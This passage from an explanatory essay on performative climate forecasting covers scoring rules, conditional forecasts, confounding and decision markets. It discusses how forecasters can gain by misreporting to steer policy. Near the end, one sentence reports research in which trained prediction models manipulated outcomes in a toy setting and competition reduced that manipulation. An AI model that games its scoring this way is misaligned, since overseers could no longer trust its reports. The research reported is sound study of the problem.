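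|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.2 | Right on average | 585 | 585 | 47 |
| 0.5 or 1.2 | Most accurate | 580 | 589 | 46 |
| 0 or 1.7 | Right on average | 585 | 585 | 115 |
| 0 or 1.7 | Most accurate | 562 | 605 | 104 |

The bias disappears if the forecaster knows k exactly and is small if the forecaster has a fair idea of how governments will react, but it grows quickly with uncertainty. In the last row, the most accurate forecast is 44 ppm too low on average. Because it understates the problem, governments do less and the CO2 level ends up 20 ppm higher. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to play down a danger that governments might act on.

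The usual test of a forecaster's rationality, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, is to plot outcomes against forecasts and fit a straight line. For a rational forecaster in a world without feedback, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin. Feedback can produce almost any slope. Suppose a central bank works out the state of the economy from its staff's inflation forecast and then does whatever is needed to bring inflation to its 2% target. Inflation then averages 2% after both high and low forecasts, so the line is flat and the forecasts look worthless, even though the bank needed them to hit its target.

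### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

The Federal Reserve's staff prepares economic forecasts, long known as the Green Book, for the committee that sets US interest rates before each of its meetings. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examined the forecasts of inflation a year ahead from 1974 to 2016, ten years at a time. The slope of actual inflation against forecast inflation was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. It was clearly negative in the mid-2000s and indistinguishable from zero in the last years of the period.

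Earlier studies had explained parts of this record differently. Christina and David Romer found no evidence of bias between 1965 and 1991. Carlos Capistrán replied in 2008 that they had missed a change in the direction of the bias partway through that period. He suggested that the Fed had disliked errors in one direction more than in the other, and that this preference had changed direction over time. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan concluded in 2016 that the forecasts had stopped being rational around 2005.

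Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model offers another explanation. It implies that forecasts will be too low when inflation is heading above the target, as in the 1970s, and too high when inflation is heading below it, as may have happened after the sharp interest rate rises of the early 1980s. In the model, the line flattens if the Fed becomes much more determined to hit its target.

They present this only as a possible explanation, and that caution is justified because they didn't estimate how strongly the Fed reacted in each period. The flattening also requires the Fed's reaction to jump suddenly from weak to almost complete, because intermediate strengths can produce very steep slopes, upwards or downwards. Since the model can produce nearly any slope, it is hard to refute by measuring slopes. But it does show that failing a test of rationality is not enough to prove a forecaster irrational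 when the forecast's readers control the outcome.

### Testing a forecast that assumed a different policy

Some forecasters deliberately ignore how policymakers will react. Central bank staff may forecast inflation assuming a given path for interest rates, and a climate modeller may forecast emissions assuming no carbon tax. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that these conditional forecasts are also biased when compared directly with what happens. The bias depends on how strongly policymakers react on average, and uncertainty about their reaction doesn't add to it. A no-policy forecast of CO2 should therefore turn out too high whenever governments act.

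It isn't always clear whether a forecast assumes a given policy or allows for how policy will respond. The Federal Reserve staff who wrote the Green Book started from an assumed path for interest rates, but they adjusted their numbers by judgment and often chose a path that hinted at where rates would have to go. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu treat the Green Book forecasts as allowing for the Fed's reaction, partly because they were more accurate than those of outside forecasters, who had every reason to allow for it.

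In 2008, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright proposed tests for conditional forecasts, which assume a particular policy. Ordinary tests check whether anyone could have predicted the forecaster's errors from information available at the time. A conditional forecast can fail such a test even if the forecaster did nothing wrong. For example, if everybody expects interest rates to rise and the forecaster has assumed that they won't, everybody can predict the error. A fair test has to allow for the difference between the policy the forecaster assumed and the one people had reason to expect.

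Suppose a modeller forecasts emissions of 50 billion tonnes in 2040 without a carbon tax. The government then introduces a $50 tax, and emissions turn out to be 40 billion. If each $5 of tax removes a billion tonnes, the tax removed 10 billion and the forecast was exactly right. But if people respond 40% more strongly, the tax removed 14 billion, emissions without it would have been 54 billion, and the forecast was too low. Judging the forecast therefore requires a separate estimate of the tax's effect, from a source such as Andersson's comparison of Sweden with similar countries. A forecaster who also supplies that estimate can choose one that makes the forecast look right.

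### Failed warnings and the excuse that someone acted

In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none had come true. About 43% of the 79 did not indicate that the date was uncertain. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions and other people in fewer than half of theirs, but predictions without any mention of it got more search results online. On average, the predicted catastrophe was 22 years away in predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away in later ones.

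Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures make the public distrust climate science as a whole, including its solid results. Their count doesn't measure trust, so this claim is a reasonable guess. Their sample is also biased toward failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. They recommend that forecasters make smaller predictions with nearer dates and publish them regularly with estimates of uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate they are.

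When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning worked. A successful warning and a false alarm both end with no catastrophe, so this claim could be used to defend any such forecast, however foolish. It therefore needs separate evidence that the warning helped prevent the catastrophe.

One way to test whether policy averted a predicted disaster is to check whether its cause changed. World CO2 emissions have more than doubled since 1970, so emissions cuts cannot explain why the collapses predicted for the 1980s or 1990s did not happen. People might have averted some of the harm in other ways, such as by building flood defences, but then there should be evidence of those measures.

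Hansen's projection passes this check convincingly. CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol covered, stopped rising, while CO2, which it didn't cover, stayed close to the projected path. If Hansen's team had exaggerated everything, CO2 should have fallen short too. But a gas can also fall short of its forecast without a treaty. Methane grew much more slowly than in Scenario B, and the slowdown came in the 1990s, before any treaty limits on methane applied.

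The dates and documents also matter if someone claims that the forecast itself prompted the action. The Montreal Protocol came too early for Hansen's testimony to have caused it. The case for Report 9 is stronger, because the British government acted on the day it came out, but the timing does not prove that ministers would have done less without the report.

For RCP8.5, the most useful evidence would be coal use in countries that had little or no climate policy. If it levelled off there too, before solar panels became cheap, the scenario's coal boom probably would not have happened even without climate policy. If it levelled off mainly where governments taxed coal or subsidised its competitors, policy explains more of the change. The comparison would be difficult because German and Chinese support made solar panels cheap everywhere, including in countries with little climate policy of their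 own.

Without evidence that a forecast prompted the policy that made it wrong, it makes sense to treat the miss as an error. American emissions forecasts were too high for years because of a recession and cheap natural gas, and forecasters often make mistakes of that size without anyone reacting to their forecasts. Forecasters can also make the claim that policy caused a miss testable by saying in advance what will happen if governments act. Hansen's team did this in 1988 with Scenario C, in which CFC emissions fell to zero by 2000. Of the team's three scenarios, it came closest to the actual CFC levels.

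## Conditional forecasts and the scoring of forecasts that guide decisions

In 1988, Hansen's team ran a separate scenario for a world that stopped emitting CFCs. A forecaster can similarly publish a CO2 forecast for each carbon tax that governments might adopt, so that choosing among those taxes doesn't make the forecast wrong. But the CO2 level expected if a tax passes may not reflect only the effect of the tax itself, and a forecaster paid for accuracy may gain by steering governments away from the best tax.

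### One number for each tax

In the threshold example, where the level in 2100 is 550 ppm with a tax and 700 ppm without it, no single-number forecast can come true. A forecast of "700 without the tax, 550 with it" is right whatever governments do, even if the 700 figure leads them to pass the tax.

Boeken and colleagues proved when a forecast of CO2 for each possible tax stays correct after it is published. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences, here from the forecast to the tax and from the tax to CO2. If the tax separates the forecast from CO2, so that the forecast tells you nothing more about CO2 once you know the tax, there is exactly one correct forecast for each tax, and publishing a forecast doesn't change which one is correct. If the diagram leaves any other connection open, a correct forecast may still exist, but the diagram can't guarantee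 it.

Investors can create such a connection. Suppose they read a forecast of 700 ppm without the tax, expect trouble for coal and cancel some power stations, which lowers the level in 2100 by 0.2 ppm for every ppm by which the forecast exceeds 450. Without the tax the level will then be 650 ppm, not 700. The correct forecast for that case is about 658 ppm, which the forecaster can find only by solving for a self-consistent forecast, as with an unconditional forecast. The forecaster could instead add coal investment to the conditions, because the theorem allows several at once. But three possible taxes and three levels of investment would require nine forecasts, and a finance minister controls only the tax.

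Direct reactions are likely when a forecast is prominent. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that the odds in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can directly influence donors, journalists and institutions. For example, the odds that President Biden would withdraw from the 2024 election reportedly rose from about 19% before his June debate to about 50% the next day, and party figures and donors then treated the odds as evidence about his chances. Nechepurenko describes the research on such effects as mixed, with stronger evidence for elites than for ordinary voters. Banks and energy companies are more like the donors than the voters, so a much-quoted CO2 forecast could well affect them without any change in the law.

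The theorem also fails if a hidden factor, such as how much a government cares about the climate, influences both the tax and CO2. Some governments care a lot and cut emissions in many ways besides a tax. Even a mildly concerned government might pass a tax after an alarming forecast, but one that passes a tax after a reassuring forecast probably cares a lot and will have lower emissions. The CO2 level to expect when a tax passes therefore depends on which forecast came before it, even though the forecast affected CO2 only through the tax.

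### "If a tax passes" and "because a tax passes"

A hidden cause also creates a problem unrelated to publication. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 are "committed" and would cut emissions by 30% by 2050 without a carbon tax, while 50 are "reluctant" and would increase them by 10%. A tax would lower either figure by 10 percentage points, but committed countries are more likely to pass one.

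| | Committed countries | Reluctant countries | Average change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a tax | 40, with a change of −40% | 10, with a change of 0% | −32% |
| Pass no tax | 10, with a change of −30% | 40, with a change of +10% | +2% |

A forecaster who can't tell whether a country is reluctant should predict that its emissions will fall by 32% if it passes a tax and rise by 2% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct on average, but the tax accounts for only 10 of the 34 points between them. If a minister in a reluctant country passes the tax expecting a 32% fall, emissions will not fall.

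The gap can also have the wrong sign. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise and the climate becomes frightening, voters demand the treaty. Bettors will therefore correctly expect higher emissions if the treaty becomes law. If alarm drove the tax in the example, so that 40 reluctant countries and 10 committed ones passed it, emissions would fall by 8% on average with the tax and by 22% without it, and the tax would appear to raise emissions by 14 points.

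Statisticians write the probability of A when B happens as P(A|B), and the probability of A when somebody makes B happen as P(A|do(B)). The minister needs the second kind of number. The engineer designing a sea wall can use the first, including the whole 32%, because news of a tax is evidence about the country that passed it.

### Isolating the effect of the tax

Energy modellers usually get the second kind of number by putting a tax into a model by hand, as Nordhaus and Yohe did in 1983. Because the modeller decides whether there is a tax, no hidden cause in the model can affect that choice. The answer is only as good as the model's assumptions about how people respond to a tax, and the Lucas critique applies to those assumptions. Forecasters who rely on judgment, past data or betting markets have to remove the influence of the hidden cause in some other way.

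Forecasters can condition on more variables. Separate forecasts for committed and reluctant countries show the correct effect of 10 points in each group, but they require knowing which countries are committed. Dynomight points out that the forecaster must include everything that influences both the tax and emissions while leaving out anything the tax changes. These requirements can conflict, for example with coal investment. Conditioning on it keeps investors' reactions to the published forecast from distorting the estimate. But if half of the tax's effect comes from preventing the construction of power stations, comparing countries with equal coal investment will show an effect of only 5 points.

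It helps a little if the policy comes before the outcome being forecast. When a forecast estimates emissions in 2050 if a tax passes next year, high emissions in 2050 can't be the cause of the tax. The forecast can still go wrong because a committed country both passes taxes early and cuts emissions in other ways.

Random decisions remove the hidden cause completely, and Dynomight describes a way to use them sparingly. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, they cancel all bets on the forecasts and decide freely. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Bettors can win money only when the choice is random, so they have reason to estimate the policy's effect. No parliament will decide on a national carbon tax by coin toss, but a government could draw lots to choose which regions or industries start paying first.

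A very close vote is the nearest thing to a coin toss in national politics. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested markets that pay out only if a vote is almost even. The Swiss referendum of 2021, in which 51.6% of voters rejected a new CO2 law, might have been close enough. But a narrow win can itself change the outcome, because companies may expect the next government to repeal a tax that passed by one point, and so build fewer clean plants than they would after a landslide.

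Forecasting small changes is the most practical remedy. A $5 rise in an existing tax is "modest" in Leeper and Zha's sense, and people learn little from it about how much a government cares about climate change. But its effect is also small. If $5 removes a billion tonnes from world emissions of 50 billion, the change is 2%, which is smaller than the usual errors in official American forecasts. Forecasters also can't add up thirty such forecasts to predict the effect of a $150 tax, because the Lucas critique applies to a change that large.

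### What a score for accuracy rewards

Forecasters also need a reason to report what they believe. The Brier score, a common way to judge forecasts of yes-or-no events, is a penalty. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster publishes f, the average penalty is

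(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term disappears when the forecaster reports the true chance, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% and zero for an event that is certain. Unlike a weather forecaster, a forecaster whose number influences policy can reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable.

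Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this in 2010 with an example that carries over to carbon policy. A government wants emissions below 20 billion tonnes in 2050. The chance of achieving this is 50% with a carbon tax and 25% with a subsidy programme, but only the forecaster knows this. The government adopts whichever policy has the higher forecast.

| What the forecaster reports | Policy adopted | Average penalty | Chance of meeting the target |
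|---|---|---|---|
| Tax 50%, subsidies 25% (the truth) | Tax | 0.25 | 50% |
| Tax 20%, subsidies 25% | Subsidies | 0.19 | 25% |

Lying about the tax lowers the forecaster's penalty by a quarter but halves the chance of success. Nobody can catch the lie, because the government never tries the tax, and the forecaster's record looks perfect because the forecast for the subsidies was correct.

A forecaster can also gain from exaggeration when there is only one number to publish. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an event whose probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by publishing

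f = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

as long as α is below one half and the result is between 0 and 1. Say that a carbon tax has a 60% chance of passing and that forecasts of success attract support. If α is 0.25, the forecaster publishes 65%, and the real chance becomes about 61%. If α is 0.4, the forecaster publishes 80% and the real chance becomes 68%. Honesty was available in both cases, since a forecast of 60% would have left the chance at 60%. Chan also studied events that become less certain when a forecast is extreme, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. There the forecaster gains by publishing a number closer to 50% than the truth.

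Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, meaning accurate once people have responded to it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no events, they showed that scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one if there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. They also proved that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. This result applies even to a forecast of whether the CO2 level in 2100 will be low, medium or high.

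Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the formula doesn't solve the problem of the tax and the subsidies either. If the government always adopts the policy that looks best and pays a single forecaster by a rule that treats all outcomes alike, there are always situations in which the forecaster gains by steering it to a worse policy. Boeken and colleagues extended this to decision-makers who may choose in any way. In their example, the decision-maker picks the hard-to-predict policy when the forecast is roughly right and the easy-to-predict one when it is wrong, so the forecaster gains by being wrong even about the policy the decision-maker adopts. No ordinary scoring rule that rewards predictability can prevent this, even though the forecast still affects the outcome only through the tax. Making a separate forecast for each tax therefore guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but doesn't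 give anyone a reason to publish it.

### Paying forecasters without rewarding manipulation

One way round the impossibility results is to give every policy some chance. Under the scheme of Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), the government might adopt the policy with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It then divides the forecaster's penalty by the chance that the adopted policy had. For an honest forecaster in the example, the average penalty is

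0.95 × (0.25/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.19/0.05) = 0.44,

and it is the same if the subsidies are the favourite. The forecaster gains nothing by changing the decision. Reporting 20% for the tax would raise the tax's share of the penalty from 0.25 to 0.34, so the lie now costs something.

Keeping forecasters honest this way requires the government to adopt the policy it believes is worse one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues proved that a market can't have fully honest incentives without some such risk. The stakes also grow as this chance shrinks, because the penalty is divided by it. A chance of 0.05 multiplies the penalty by 20, and a chance of 0.001 would multiply it by 1,000. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to a policy they think is terrible, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose it.

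A second approach gives the forecaster a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, showed that a government can get honest advice by giving or selling the expert shares that pay more when the government does better. For example, it could sell shares that pay $1 if emissions are below the target in 2050, charging 10 cents for the first, 20 cents for the second and so on. An expert who knows that the best policy has a 50% chance of meeting the target will buy until the price reaches 50 cents, and then recommend that policy because it makes the shares worth most.

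Paying the expert in shares reveals only how good the best policy is on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that any extra reward for accurate probabilities gives the expert a reason to recommend predictable policies. For example, a Brier-type score, in a form where higher is better, averages 0.1 for a best policy with ten equally likely outcomes and 1 for a bad policy with one certain outcome. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution, in which the government adds an accuracy bonus smaller than the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. The government has to know that difference to set the bonus.

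The larger difficulty for climate policy is that shares need a measure of success. A target such as 20 billion tonnes is easy to write into a contract, but it ignores what the policy costs. A contract that covered everything the government cares about would need a price for the damage from CO2, and Pindyck's objections to the social cost of carbon would apply to that price.

Hudson's own solution needs no such measure. The government hires two forecasters and pays each one their own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each gets zero whichever policy the government adopts, so neither gains by influencing the choice. For each policy, the government uses the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely reports 20% for the tax and the other honestly reports 50%, the government adopts the tax, and the honest forecaster gains 0.09 on average while the other loses the same amount.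 If both report 20%, either can gain 0.09 on average by reporting 50% instead.

This scheme looks the most usable, since a government could add a fixed fee to make the work worthwhile for the forecasters. But the main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which nobody does for a carbon tax. A government may also be unwilling to ignore the gloomier forecast whenever the two disagree. With two forecasters, it can average their forecasts instead, if its preferences meet a condition that economists usually assume. Hudson has tested the scheme only in a toy environment, where competition reduced manipulation by trained prediction models.

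None of these schemes stops a forecaster who profits from the policy itself from misreporting. A consultant with coal shares might accept a bad score to prevent a tax. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for such people, but a government can offset an expert's incentive to misreport only if it knows roughly what the expert stands to gain. Chan's simplest remedy is a fixed salary with audits and penalties for misreporting. An auditor would need some idea of the true probability, though, and a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one.

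### Decision markets

Hanson proposed using betting markets to choose policies. In these decision markets, traders bet on the outcome under each possible policy, and the organiser refunds bets on the policies the government rejects. A government could open one market on 2050 emissions if it passes a $50 carbon tax and another on 2050 emissions if it passes no tax. This avoids the circularity of setting a tax from bets on the tax itself.

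The refunds mean that nobody scores the forecasts for the rejected policy. Chen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a manager who uses two markets to choose between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, but one trader knows that A's chance is really 70%. The trader can profit from this knowledge only if the manager hires A, because bets on A are otherwise refunded. The trader therefore bets against B until B's price falls below 70%, and the manager hires A, the worse developer.

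Traders who don't try to manipulate anything can still produce misleading prices. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* shows why with two coins ("futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by such markets). Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher price and refunds contracts on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they might learn its type before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back. If it always lands heads, they win. In a real market run this way, with coin B's type revealed a day before the close, traders pushed B's price far above A's.

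A new clean technology is like coin B. Suppose a trial will show whether the technology works before a government decides whether to subsidise it. Bets on emissions with the subsidy will stand only if the trial succeeds, so the market will make the subsidy look better than it would to someone deciding today. Dynomight also proved that no pay-out formula removes this bias if the organiser cancels the bets whenever the price is too low.

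Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in such cases are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before the decision is made. He would let people with inside information trade and would have the government announce each decision just before making it, so that no new information can arrive in between. If the decision date is uncertain, the government can open a new market at every possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

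These remedies suit a ministry that sets a tax rate on a fixed day each year, but they suit a first carbon tax much less well, because a parliament may take years to pass one while news about elections, costs and the weather keeps arriving. The people with inside information would be legislators betting on their own votes. The problem of the committed and reluctant countries also affects markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* pointed out this general weakness in 2015, with an example in which a society governed by markets makes the wrong decision. Market prices are still useful evidence, much like a correlation in past data, but a government shouldn't read the gap between two prices as the effect of a tax.

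### Scoring a forecast of 2100

None of these payments can be made until someone observes the outcome. A forecaster who in 2026 predicts the CO2 level in 2100 will probably not be alive to collect. A prize of $1 million paid to an heir in 2100 is worth only about $27,000 today at an interest rate of 5%, which is a weak reason to spend years improving a forecast.

The long wait also rules out methods that depend on repetition. Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability by estimating the second term of the Brier formula, p(1 − p), and subtracting it from the penalty. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under each policy the government adopts, but there will be only one in 2100.

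A self-resolving market pays traders without waiting for the outcome, by rewarding them for agreeing with well-informed later traders. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses the first such market that gives traders a reason to be honest about things nobody can check. It concludes that this works only if traders share a common prior, meaning that they would all have the same beliefs if they had the same information. People often disagree about climate politics even when they have the same facts. Without a common prior, traders may do better by guessing what others will believe than by forecasting what will happen in 2100.

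The remaining option is to score forecasts of something that happens sooner. The CO2 level responds too slowly to be a good indicator, as the early accuracy of Nordhaus and Yohe's forecast showed. If governments cut emissions in a straight line to zero over thirty years, then after five years emissions are 17% lower than if they had stayed constant, but the CO2 level is only about 1 ppm lower. The number of coal-fired power stations under construction may show the difference sooner still.

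Emissions are a noisier measure, though. The pandemic cut world emissions by about 5% in 2020, roughly as much as 18 months of steady progress towards zero would, and climate policy did not cause the drop. A recession can make a forecaster look very good or very bad for several years.

The quickest indicators are the least useful for learning how parliaments respond to a warning, because parliaments have not had time to respond. A forecaster whose pay depends on five-year results also has no reason to study slow changes, such as the replacement of steelworks, that have little effect before 2031 but a large effect by 2100.

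Conditional forecasts of small policy changes are the most promising to score. Dozens of governments now price carbon and change their rates every few years. For each increase, forecasters could predict emissions from heating or transport three years later, with and without the increase. Economists would have to estimate emissions in the case that didn't occur, as Andersson did with a synthetic Sweden. The scores would therefore contain some error, but they would show which forecasters understand how people respond to carbon taxes. Extrapolating from a $5 increase to a century of policy would still require judgment.

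### Accurate numbers and useful warnings

Some people would question whether accuracy should be the goal. In the invented forecast for 2100 with k = 0.5, publishing the self-consistent number leads to a level of 617 ppm, while publishing 700 ppm frightens governments into holding the level to 575 ppm. Anyone who judges forecasts by their results will prefer the inaccurate forecast, because the level ends up 42 ppm lower, which at the rates used earlier avoids almost 0.3°C of warming.

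Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists expect governments to act, but worry that a forecast which allows for that action will make it seem unnecessary. The article uses this to explain why scientists sound more alarming in the media than in their papers. The explanation is plausible, but the article gives no evidence about what scientists intend. Nechepurenko raises a related question about betting markets, asking whether accuracy is the right test once people coordinate their behaviour around a published number. In the 2024 American election, the most prominent market was also the least accurate, so the forecasts people follow aren't necessarily the most accurate ones.

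The case for exaggeration depends on continued trust in the forecaster. If governments learn that forecasters publish frightening numbers for effect, they will discount the next forecast. If this halves their response, from k = 0.5 to 0.25, a forecast of 700 ppm leads to about 638 ppm, which is worse than the 617 ppm that an honest forecast achieves with full trust. Alarm can also discourage action, as in Kopec's account of climate talks.

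A more basic objection is that readers can't draw any conclusion from a forecast that may be far from the real probability, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty. An engineer who builds a sea wall for a forecast of 700 ppm wastes money if the forecaster privately expected 575. The forecaster has also decided for everyone how much governments should spend on avoiding warming.

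Conditional forecasts remove most of the conflict between telling the truth and giving an effective warning, as Unfolding Atlas argues. A forecaster can truthfully publish 700 ppm as the level without new policy, and add a separate forecast of what will happen. If governments react only to the 700, the second forecast is 575, and both are correct. If they react to the average of the two, the second is 600, still lower than the 617 that results from publishing the self-consistent forecast alone. However, readers forget conditions, as they did with Report 9 and RCP8.5, so the two numbers have to appear together wherever the forecast does.

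The case for choosing a forecast by its usefulness is stronger when any of several forecasts would come true if published, as in the earlier example of governments that follow one another. A forecaster who publishes 500 ppm instead of 700 because it is the better outcome hasn't misled anyone about what will happen. But the forecaster has chosen the outcome for the whole world, and another forecaster who owns coal shares could publish 700 and be just as accurate. Publishing both numbers, with the expectations that lead to each, would at least show governments that they have a choice.
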